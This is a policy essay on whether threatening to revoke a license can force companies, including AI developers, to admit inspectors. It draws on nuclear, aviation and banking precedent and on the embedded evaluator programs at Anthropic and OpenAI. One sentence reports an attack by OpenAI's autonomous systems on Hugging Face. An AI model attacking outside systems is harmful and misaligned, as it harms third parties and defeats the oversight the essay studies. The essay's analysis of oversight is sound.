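# License revocation as the threat behind regulators' access to companies, and whether it could work on AI developers

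## Licenses, revocation and the regulator's right to enter

A license is official permission to do something that is illegal without it. In the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a power reactor. Banks hold a comparable permission called a charter, and aircraft makers hold a production certificate, which lets them build aircraft of an approved design under their own quality system. The legal details differ, but the authority that grants each permission can also revoke it, so "license" here refers to all three.

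Such licenses often require companies to let officials in. Some regulators go beyond periodic visits and use embedded inspectors, who work inside the company continuously. A company that shuts officials out breaks the terms of its license and could, in principle, lose it. Large companies almost never lose their licenses, so there is some doubt about how effective the threat is.

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for a regulator that could revoke AI developers' licenses. Senator John Kennedy had asked the witnesses how they would regulate AI. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman said he would first create an agency to license AI projects whose capabilities passed a set threshold. It would also have the power to "take that license away" from a developer and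 to enforce safety standards. Two years later he returned to the Senate with a different emphasis, calling for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Congress has not created the agency, and American AI developers have no such license. Whether one would get inspectors into an AI company depends on what powers it gives the regulator and what happens when a company refuses them entry.

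### Ways to withdraw or narrow a license

Revocation permanently ends a company's license, so the company must stop the licensed activity and apply again from the beginning if it wants to resume. Suspension is temporary and can cover the whole company, one site or one product. A suspended company can usually recover its permission by giving the regulator what it asked for, so the two sides have much more to bargain over than they would after revocation.

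A regulator can refuse to renew a license only if the license has an end date. Refusing renewal looks easier than revocation because the company must show that it deserves another term. But a US federal agency cannot end a license by leaving a timely renewal application undecided. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies act, the company keeps its old license until the agency decides.

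The same statute slows revocation and suspension by ordinarily requiring an agency to give the company written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings. The agency may skip that step if the company acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Locking out an inspector on purpose would probably count as willful, though a company with good lawyers would contest that.

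A regulator can also leave the license in force and change what it permits. A shutdown order stops operations. An output cap limits how much the company may produce or, for a bank, how large its assets may grow. An order with conditions lets the company keep operating if it makes stated changes or admits monitors. Where the law requires separate approval for each product, batch or release, the regulator can also stop sales by withholding the next approval while the license stays in force.

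### Contract, statute and license condition

Outsiders can get into a company on three legal bases, and they differ most in what follows a refusal.

The weakest basis for access is a voluntary contract, in which the company agrees to admit an outside assessor and the agreement fixes what the assessor may see. If the company later breaks the agreement, no official has a rule to enforce. The assessor can complain in public, walk away or sue. Suing is a weak remedy because courts usually award money for a broken contract instead of ordering performance, and an assessor who took no fee would struggle to show a financial loss.

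A statute can instead impose the duty on every company of a given type, licensed or not. If a company refuses entry, the regulator must then act, and it often needs a court's help. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho had turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector. The statute expressly authorized the inspection, but the US Supreme Court held that the owner could insist on a warrant. The Court recognized an exception for trades with a long history of close government supervision, such as liquor and firearms. AI development has no comparable history. A company that defies a warrant or court order risks punishment for contempt, but it can keep operating as before until then, so it benefits from delay.

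The third basis is a condition of the license itself. Reactor licenses are subject to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, one of which requires operators to give the commission's resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". An operator that refused would violate its license. The commission could then fine it, order changes, or suspend or revoke the license on its own authority, without first asking a court to order access. The operator would have to either comply or demand a hearing and later appeal. The bases overlap in practice, because a statute usually supports the license condition, but the condition is what puts the company's permission to operate at stake in a dispute over access.

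Even the clearest right to enter needs a sanction behind it. Inspectors do not force their way in, and entering an AI company's office would reveal little without an employee's help. The evidence is in training records, test results and staff messages stored on computers, so someone at the company has to create an account for the inspectors, find the files and explain them. Suppose that handing over a set of records would cost a company $50 million in lost sales, and that the largest possible fine for withholding them is $1 million. A manager who considers only the money will withhold the records and pay the fine. Legislators who write AI bills face this problem when they set a penalty for refusal. Revocation appeals to regulators because, for most companies, no document is worth more than the business, but the threat works only if the company expects the regulator to carry it out.

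### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outside assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in late 2026 enter under contract. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that his pledge followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

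Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic supplies the team's six members with equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

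The loss of the veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, followed two weeks later. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The most likely explanation is that the later study drew on more material that Anthropic wanted to keep private. It used internal data and documents, whereas the earlier review relied on a single internal report.

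OpenAI's program is narrower. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site, starting in early December, to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. OpenAI also sees the report before release and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an unredacted version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce takes no payment and says its access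 is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on publication. OpenAI may request delays before publication and redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish claims that rest on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so publicly.

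Ending access is even easier than restricting it. The Transluce and Apollo pilots both run for fixed periods, so OpenAI can end access by declining another round. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, and Transluce cannot insist on one under the terms it published. Anthropic's commitment has no end date, but Amodei's essay described it as unilateral, and a company can usually withdraw a unilateral promise, with some damage to its reputation. Gyges, writing a month before the METR agreement, argued that Anthropic can revoke at its discretion any authority METR has over it. That judgment is harsh, but it describes voluntary access fairly. Mowshowitz was kinder about OpenAI's program. He thought it worth welcoming because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but he also concluded that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Companies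 deserve some credit for admitting assessors voluntarily, but they also set the terms because nobody compels them to give access.

### Refusal and partial obstruction

None of these companies has refused to let its assessors in, and a company with a legal duty to give access would rarely need to. Outright refusal means keeping the inspector out or declining to hand over what the inspector asked for. A company can also obstruct an inspection partially, by appearing to cooperate while holding back enough to weaken it. It may deliver documents late, black out the parts that matter, or define the inspector's task so narrowly that it excludes the awkward questions.

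OpenAI's program restricts the scope of its assessors' work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Von Arx's complaint is still serious, because assessors learn from unplanned conversations what to ask about next.

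Under a contract, however, such limits are part of the terms, so OpenAI violates nothing by keeping to them. The same limits at a nuclear plant would breach the rule on unfettered access. Whether a restriction counts as obstruction therefore depends on how much access the company was required to give.

Voluntary assessors have the right to tell the public what the company held back, which is a modest substitute for a sanction. METR used this right in its November study, prompting Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, to write to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. His interest was justified, because METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speedup. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial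 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on December 4 that it would not provide the unredacted report because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that won't publish it. This is a strong argument because a rival learns nothing from a document that stays in a committee's files, although a company may reasonably worry about leaks. The letter named no consequence for missing the deadline.

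Anthropic thus let METR see the evidence but kept much of it out of the published study, and it refused the committee, at least at first. A regulator would find the refusal much easier to punish, because it happens on a particular day and the company can hardly deny it. Redactions and delays are matters of degree, and companies can often give a respectable reason for them, such as security or trade secrets. A regulator that threatened to close a company over a few blacked-out pages would look absurd, and the company would know it. To make partial obstruction punishable at all, a license would have to specify which systems the inspector may use, how quickly the company must answer, and who has the final say on redactions.

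## When a company believes the threat to close it

Even a company that turns inspectors away can still question whether the regulator would really close it. The answer depends on how much closure would harm the company and how much it would harm everyone else. A simple two-step model treats these harms separately.

### A model of refusal

The company first decides whether to admit the inspectors, and if it refuses, the regulator decides whether to impose the threatened sanction. Let c be what access costs the company, including staff time, delayed products, the risk of leaks and any trouble that follows from what the inspectors find. Let L be its loss if the sanction is imposed. Let q be the company's estimate of the chance that the regulator imposes the sanction and that the sanction survives in court. A company that cares only about money admits the inspectors if q × L > c.

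If the company refuses, the regulator has to decide whether to carry out its threat. It would gain whatever access the sanction eventually produces and a reputation for firmness that will make the next company more careful. It acts only if these gains together outweigh the harm the sanction would do to customers, workers, markets and the state. The company can work this out in advance, so its estimate of q is largely a guess about how the regulator and the courts will behave after a refusal.

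Revoking a company's license may remove a danger, but it doesn't get inspectors in, because a closed company has little left to inspect. A suspension or an output cap that ends when the company opens its files is a better way to get access.

The figures below are invented to illustrate the model. They are in billions of dollars, and access costs the company 2.

| Threat | Loss to the company (L) | Chance it happens (q) | Expected loss (q × L) | Chance needed to outweigh c = 2 |
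|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the license | 500 | 0.2% | 1 | more than 0.4% |
| Capping output | 10 | 60% | 6 | more than 20% |

The company would refuse access if it faced only the threat of revocation, since its expected loss of 1 is less than the cost of access. It would give in to the threat of a cap, although a cap would hurt it only a fiftieth as much as revocation. The regulator's own costs and benefits explain why q differs between the two threats. Suppose that access is worth 3 to the regulator and a reputation for firmness is worth 4. A cap with a public cost of 5 is then worth imposing, but a revocation with a public cost of 300 is not. The chance of revocation stays slightly above zero because the company can't be sure how the regulator values access and reputation, or what a scandal or an angry minister might lead the regulator to do.

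The last column of the table contains the best argument for revocation. The threat fails at a 0.2% chance of revocation but would succeed at anything above 0.4%, and no board can tell one chance in 500 from one in 250. Closure would also end the directors' careers, so they may fear it more than the expected loss suggests. So even a barely credible threat to close a company can work when L is this large.

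The argument is good, but it depends on c, the cost of access, staying small. If inspectors might find a reason to halt the company's main product, access could cost 50, and the chance of revocation would then have to exceed 10%. Managers may also treat a very small chance as no chance. In *Responsive Regulation*, an influential book on how regulators enforce rules, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that firms will probably ignore a maximum penalty that a regulator lacks the political capacity to impose. Governments often overlook this. In *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) observe that Australia and other countries drastically increased their sanctions for cartels on the assumption that businesses weigh the costs and gains of obeying.

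People may fear a penalty without calculating how likely it is. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a taxpayer who thinks of cheating, then of "trouble with the Tax Office", and drops the idea before working out any odds. A vague fear of closure could affect a manager in the same way. Large companies, however, employ lawyers to estimate such risks, so their managers have more than a vague fear to go on.

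### Companies the public depends on

As customers come to depend on a company, L rises and q falls. Suppose, again with invented figures, that closure would cost a young company 20 and that its customers could switch to a rival within a week. The regulator might well revoke its license after a refusal, so the company puts q at 25% and its expected loss at 5. It lets the inspectors in. Ten years later, hospitals, banks and government departments run on its products, and closure would cost it 500. Closing it would now hurt those customers too, so the company puts q at only 0.2%. Its expected loss has fallen to 1, a fifth of what it was, even though closure would cost it 25 times as much.

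Growth reduces the expected loss only if q shrinks faster than L grows, which depends on how easily customers can replace the company. If several rivals sell the same thing as a highly valuable company, closing it would cost its owners a fortune but do the public little harm, so the threat of revocation is about as believable as it can be. A leading AI company would be protected more by its customers' lack of alternatives than by its size.

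### How a regulator can commit itself

The economist Thomas Schelling studied threats of this kind during the Cold War, when the United States was threatening nuclear retaliation that could have ruined both sides. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he examined threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out once the other side had defied them. He observed that their credibility may depend on how much carrying them out would hurt the threatener. A threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, because nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds.

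A threat can be believable even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. People often assume otherwise, an assumption Slantchev (2014) sets out to disprove in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. So a threat to revoke a company's license could be credible even if revocation would hurt the public more than the company, provided the regulator would rather accept that harm than back down.

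Schelling's remedy was commitment, in which the threatener gives up its freedom to back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later recollection of how he came to the idea, he quotes his own formula that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, only the other driver can prevent the crash. Less dangerously, a threatener can stake its reputation on acting, make a legal commitment to a third party, or hand the decision to an agent who has a professional interest in carrying out the threat and suffers none of the further consequences.

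Regulators can adapt each of these methods. An agency head can announce that any refusal will lead to a suspension, so that backing down would be humiliating. The law can give the decision to an independent board that isn't responsible for the economy. Legislators can make the sanction automatic. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black 2008) mentions a US banking statute that specifies what the deposit insurer should do when a bank's capital falls to particular levels. Even the written notice that American agencies must ordinarily give before revoking a license can help, since it leaves the company with the last clear chance to avoid the sanction.

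Automatic sanctions are less binding than they look, because legislators can repeal them and officials can avoid triggering them. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that juries who consider death an excessive sentence for rape won't convict rapists, and that many police officers decline to arrest drunk drivers where prison is mandatory. An inspector might well record a refusal as a scheduling problem if he or she knew that reporting the refusal would close a company with thousands of employees.

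Schelling also calculated how likely a punishment must be for a threat to work. If, compared with complying, the target gains 1 when it defies the threat unpunished and loses X when it is punished, the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X). This is the same condition as q × L > c. In the revocation example, a company that refuses saves 2 if it goes unpunished and loses 498 if it is punished, which is the 500 penalty less the 2 it saved. X is therefore 498/2, or 249, and the chance of punishment must exceed one in 250, or 0.4%.

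The threatener also has to limit the chance that it will carry out the threat, because some targets will refuse whatever happens. They may have misunderstood the threat, or the threatener may have misjudged them. Let P be the chance of such a refusal, and let Y be the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, where a successful threat is a gain of 1. By Schelling's calculation, the threat is worth making only if the chance of carrying it out after a refusal is below (1 − P)/(P × Y). If P is 10% and the regulator would lose 100 times what access is worth by revoking the license, the chance of revocation after a refusal must be below 9%.

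The regulator in this example would therefore gain by threatening closure if it could keep the probability of closing the company between 0.4% and 9%. It can't decide by lottery whether to revoke a license, but it can start a case that an independent tribunal will decide. The company then faces a small chance of closure even if no one believes the regulator wants to close it. The threat fails if the regulator can drop the case at will, because the company will expect it to.

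### Why partial obstruction is harder to deter

A company that hands over most of what inspectors ask for faces the lowest q. Suppose it withholds a tenth of the documents, and these account for 1.5 of the 2 that full access would cost it. The regulator has most of the evidence and doesn't know what is missing. It would struggle to persuade a court that the gap justifies closure, and closure would still harm the public just as much. If the company estimates q at 0.01%, its expected loss from revocation is 0.05, a thirtieth of what it saves by withholding the documents.

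Schelling described this tactic from the target's side. When a forbidden act can be divided into steps but the only threatened retaliation is a large one, the target can proceed a little at a time and never do anything dramatic enough to trigger it. He proposed dividing the threat as well. If a donor country threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, because the break would hurt both countries. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse is easier to believe, and the recipient learns from the first few cuts to expect more.

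He also advised attaching threats to visible acts instead of intentions, and leaving little room for judgment about when to carry them out. For an inspection, this suggests a fixed penalty for each day a document is late, whatever the reason. The penalty would have to be large by the company's standards, since even $1 million a day comes to only $365 million a year, far less than the $1.5 billion saved in this example.

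### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite reached a similar view of divided threats, partly through Braithwaite's fieldwork among nursing home inspectors, mining companies and drug manufacturers. They criticized giving an agency only one drastic power. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, using that power will be politically impossible except in extraordinary cases, so the regulator's demand for cooperation has "little credibility".

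Ayres and Braithwaite proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with mild measures and moves to harsher ones if the company doesn't cooperate. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or temporary license suspension, and finally permanent revocation. The pyramid is wide at the base because most enforcement happens there, and narrow at the tip because very little does. They thought this set of sanctions might suit workplace safety, environmental protection and nursing homes, but not banking.

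The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates. This strategy of punishing defiance and forgiving quickly comes from game theory, where it is called tit for tat. A company might pay a modest fine if that ended the matter, but it will reconsider if continued refusal leads to a cap on its sales. The company also finds it hard to work out which sanctions the regulator could really deliver, which gives the regulator room to bluff.

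Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators persuade companies more effectively when they can also impose a severe sanction. They called a regulator that has great power but acts gently a "benign big gun". The idea drew on an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, which had identified a group that had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. For example, the Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke broadcasters' licenses. These agencies also rarely prosecuted anyone.

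Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the study couldn't measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. It therefore showed that some powerful regulators rely on persuasion, but not that their power made anyone obey. An agency that had given in to its industry would have looked much the same in the study.

They also acknowledged that an unused power is fragile. The first time an agency tries to use it, a court may rule against the agency or politicians may force it to retreat, and every other company will notice. But one famous case in which an agency defeats a powerful company can support its reputation for years. Revocation therefore has a role in the pyramid even when it is very unlikely. If a large company is sure that the regulator will never revoke its license, however, the pyramid effectively ends at the harshest sanction the company believes the regulator would use.

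### Criticism and tests of the pyramid

Baldwin and Black, two legal scholars at the London School of Economics, collected the main objections. The most relevant here is that some sanctions at the top of the pyramid, such as revoking a major utility's license, may be so severe that a regulator can never use them, and even threatening to do so isn't credible. Ayres and Braithwaite had said much the same about agencies with a single drastic power and proposed adding intermediate sanctions, but Baldwin and Black found that many regulators don't have enough of those. Courts may also impose trivial fines, and an agency may fear the political consequences of using harsher sanctions.

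Other objections concern gradual escalation itself. Where a risk could be catastrophic, the regulator may need to start with severe measures instead of sending a letter and waiting. Some regulators deal with a company too rarely to establish a pattern of response, and where several agencies share a field, the company may not know which of them to take seriously. Harsh measures can also damage a relationship that the regulator later wants to restore, which is a serious problem for embedded inspectors because they depend on the staff's help.

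Baldwin and Black also report the legal scholar Karen Yeung's complaint that the pyramid can be unfair. The regulator's response depends on how well a company cooperates instead of how much harm it has done, so a cooperative company that caused serious damage may get off lightly while a stubborn one is punished harshly for a minor breach. The complaint is weaker when the dispute is about access, because failing to cooperate is then the offense itself, though a court could still find closure disproportionate.

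Braithwaite later narrowed the theory in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, which draws on research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Braithwaite concludes that this refutes the benign big gun as a general theory of regulating social action. Armed struggle is very different from licensing, so the finding does little to weaken the case for a tough sanction against companies, but it shows that a more severe final threat can make things worse.

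Tests of the theory in business regulation are few, and their results are mixed. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) noted that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, although Ayres and Braithwaite had built it on substantial fieldwork. For *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), Van der Heijden searched more than a thousand journal articles that cite Ayres and Braithwaite's book and found 30 that directly assessed how the approach performed. These covered 24 separate cases, 19 of which involved some form of tit for tat. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how officials applied it and how companies experienced it.

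Van der Heijden found no strong body of evidence that the approach improves regulation, except in taxation. Braithwaite is more confident, and his web page *Responsive regulation* lists several studies as evidence that it works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. Van der Heijden's mixed tally deserves more weight than a list chosen by the theory's co-author. However, the cases concern responsive regulation as a whole, so they can't show how much a distant threat of revocation contributes.

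Van der Heijden's review cites research suggesting that the approach works better when companies know the regulator will follow through, and that a reputation for softness weakens compliance across an industry. Parker and Nielsen's study of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission found that seeing the commission as a threat somewhat influenced how businesses managed compliance. Seeing it as both strong and fair also improved their attitudes. Both findings support the view that companies respond to what they believe about a regulator, which may differ considerably from its legal powers.

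### Why rare revocations prove little

A regulator that has never revoked a large company's license may still pose a real threat because, as Schelling pointed out, nobody carries out a successful threat. If every company believed it would lose its license for refusing inspectors, none would refuse and the regulator would have nothing to punish. When a regulator does revoke a license, the threat has failed in that case, though the revocation may make the next threat more believable.

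Three regulators could each supervise 50 companies for 20 years without revoking a license, even if only the first had a threat that worked. Its companies would fear closure and always let the inspectors in. Under the second, nine companies would refuse, and the regulator would settle for less access each time. The third regulator's inspectors would ask for so little that no company had a reason to refuse.

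A count of revocations is therefore useful only alongside a record of serious refusals and what followed them. Even frequent revocations can mislead if all the companies that lost their licenses were small. They show that the regulator is willing to act when closing a company would do little harm to the public, but a large company has good reason to think its own case is different.

Better evidence would come from how companies and regulators behave around a dispute:

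- A company refuses access, receives an explicit threat to its license, and gives way soon afterwards, with no fine or court order that could explain the change.
- The regulator responds to a refusal by starting formal proceedings instead of reducing its demands.
- Before any dispute, the regulator has arranged for other suppliers to take over the company's customers, which lowers the public cost of closing it.
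- Board minutes, legal advice or warnings to investors treat the loss of the license as a real possibility.
- Large companies obstruct inspectors no more often than small ones under the same rules.
- Obstruction increases after a court or a politician weakens the power to revoke.

The first kind of evidence is the most persuasive, but cases are hard to find because a threat made in a private meeting may leave no public trace if the company gives way. The last kind would also be strong evidence, since it shows what companies do when the threat changes and little else does. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted this kind of research after the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called his own agency "a toothless tiger" in 1987. They wondered whether the industry had stopped fearing the powers the agency still had.

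Partial obstruction makes all of this evidence harder to interpret, because a regulator can count the times a company turned its inspectors away but not the documents it never learned about. A long record without refusals may mean that companies fear for their licenses, or that they have found less obvious ways to keep inspectors from seeing what matters.

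## How often reactor licenses, bank charters and production certificates are revoked

No US regulator is known to have revoked an operating power reactor's license or a large aircraft maker's production certificate to punish misconduct. No official list confirms this, but a closure on that scale would be hard to overlook. There is also no known case of regulators using a 1992 law that lets them revoke the charters of banks convicted of money laundering.

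| Licensees | Approximate number | Known revocations for misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | 130 since the 1950s, of which more than 90 still operate | None |
| US makers of large passenger jets | 4 since the 1950s, of which only Boeing remains | None |
| US banks and savings institutions with federal deposit insurance | 14,000 in 1992 and more than 4,000 today | None under the 1992 law |

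Four aircraft makers are too few to show much about a regulator's willingness to revoke a certificate. Banks are more informative because regulators have overseen thousands of them, and several banks have admitted serious crimes.

### Reactors

Under Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may revoke a license for a false statement in the application, failure to run the plant as the license requires, or a breach of any NRC rule. A single breach of the rule on inspectors' access would therefore be legal grounds for revocation. The NRC may also revoke a license if an inspection reveals anything that would have justified refusing it. The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.100 repeats these grounds and extends them to suspension and modification.

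Once it has met the usual notice requirement, the commission issues an order. The operator, or anyone else whose interests the order affects, can demand a hearing, and the losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court.

Congress foresaw in 1954 that the public might still need a plant whose owner had lost its license. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission order that someone take possession of the plant and run it for as long as "public convenience and necessity" requires, with fair compensation for the owner. This should make the threat of revocation more credible, since the plant could keep supplying power. But the commission doesn't run reactors, so it would have to rely on the company's own operators or borrow a crew from another utility that would not know the plant.

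Revocation also suits reactors badly because a reactor that has shut permanently still has radioactive fuel on site. Its owner keeps a license until it has finished cleaning up, and the commission wants a responsible company to hold that license, especially after an accident.

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had about as strong a case for revoking a license as it is likely to get. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressurized coolant. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* addresses a February 2003 petition in which Congressman Dennis Kucinich asked the commission to revoke the operator's license immediately. The operator kept its license, and the plant restarted in March 2004.

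The commission later fined the operator $5.45 million. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly given the commission false information about the reactor's condition. This was a very serious form of partial obstruction, and false statements are a legal ground for revocation. Even so, a large utility could afford the penalties.

The commission's milder actions are hard to count. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* lists significant cases since 1996, but it puts orders that modify, suspend or revoke a license in one category. It also mixes power reactors with research reactors and plants being dismantled. A reader has to open the individual orders to find out what happened to each license.

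### Aircraft makers

Section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reinspect the holder of a production certificate at any time. The agency may then amend, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's certificate if it decides that air safety and the public interest require doing so.

Before acting, the FAA must tell the company its reasons and, except in an emergency, hear the company's answer. The company can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, and then to a federal court. The certificate normally stays in force until the board decides, but if the FAA declares an emergency, its order takes effect immediately and the board has 60 days to rule. The company can also ask the board for a quick ruling on whether the emergency is real.

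The FAA could lawfully stop an aircraft maker's production almost overnight. It came closest to saying so in early 2024, after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. That March, Leeham News reported in *"If something requires us to cease production, we will do that:" FAA* (2024) that the agency was considering whether to suspend Boeing's production certificate if changes to the company's safety culture didn't satisfy it. The certificate stayed in force. A suspension would have hurt many companies that had done nothing wrong, because Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets and airlines waiting for its planes can't quickly switch to Airbus, which has its own backlog.

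### The 1992 money-laundering law

Banks lose their charters for misconduct under different laws, the oldest from the Civil War. Under *Violation of provisions of chapter* (12 USC 93), a national bank forfeits its charter if its directors knowingly break the national banking laws. But the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters and supervises national banks, must first sue in federal court and win.

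Congress added a more direct route in 1992, after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International. Authorities had shut that bank the year before, amid allegations that its customers included Saddam Hussein and the Medellín cartel. The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act, often called the bank "death penalty," set out the following procedure for national banks in section 93(d):

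1. A court convicts the bank of money laundering, or of knowingly handling the proceeds of certain crimes, under section 1956 or 1957 of title 18.
2. The attorney general sends the Comptroller written notice of the conviction.
3. The Comptroller must notify the bank that he or she intends to end its charter, and must schedule a hearing.
4. After the hearing, the Comptroller decides whether to revoke the charter.
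5. The bank can challenge the decision in court.

The third step is optional if the conviction is for one of the lesser offenses in sections 5322 and 5324 of title 31. These include willfully running an inadequate anti-money-laundering program and breaking up cash deposits to avoid reporting rules.

The law never requires the Comptroller to revoke a bank's charter. The Comptroller must weigh what senior managers knew, whether the bank had policies meant to prevent the crime, how fully it cooperated with investigators, what controls it has added since, and how far closure would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit. A bank that opens its files is therefore more likely to keep its charter. This is a sensible use of the threat of revocation, but it encourages cooperation only if banks expect the hearing to happen.

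The companion provision for state-chartered banks is 12 USC 1818(w). The state controls the charter, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must start proceedings to end the bank's deposit insurance after a money laundering conviction, and may do so after a conviction for one of the lesser offenses. Few ordinary banks could keep their customers without insurance, so losing it would have much the same effect as losing the charter. Existing deposits would stay insured for at least six months, giving customers time to switch banks.

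### How banks avoid the hearing

No bank lost its charter under the anti-money-laundering law in its first 32 years, according to American Banker's *The anti-money-laundering lever that regulators have never used* (October 2024). Prosecutors and banks found several ways to avoid revocation.

Riggs, a Washington bank that had taken more than $10 million in deposits from the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, pleaded guilty in 2005 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law requiring banks to detect and report suspicious money. By the time the plea was final, PNC, a larger bank, had agreed to buy Riggs. The 1992 law exempts a buyer that acquires a guilty bank in good faith, so Riggs's customers and branches could pass to PNC without a dispute over the charter. This was a reasonable outcome, since the owners gave up the bank without the public losing its services.

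HSBC, a global bank, let drug cartels launder more than $881 million but avoided a conviction. In 2012 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps certain promises. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion. According to *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, but the department's leaders overruled it because they feared serious harm to the financial system. The report also found that Britain's financial regulator had influenced the decision. The staff were hostile to the Obama administration, but the internal Treasury records they obtained make their account hard to dismiss.

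U.S. Bancorp used the same method in 2018, after prosecutors charged it with willfully failing to run an adequate anti-money-laundering program and to report suspicious activity. Because these were lesser offenses, the Comptroller could have chosen whether to hold the hearing even if the bank had been convicted. The agreement was with the parent company and did not result in a conviction.

The case closest to a refusal of access came the same year. Rabobank's California subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the Comptroller's examiners, from whom it had concealed failings in its anti-money-laundering program. It forfeited about $369 million and kept its charter. American Banker explains that a guilty plea to obstructing an examination doesn't raise the question of revocation under the 1992 law, which is strange because a bank that launders money may face a hearing on its charter.

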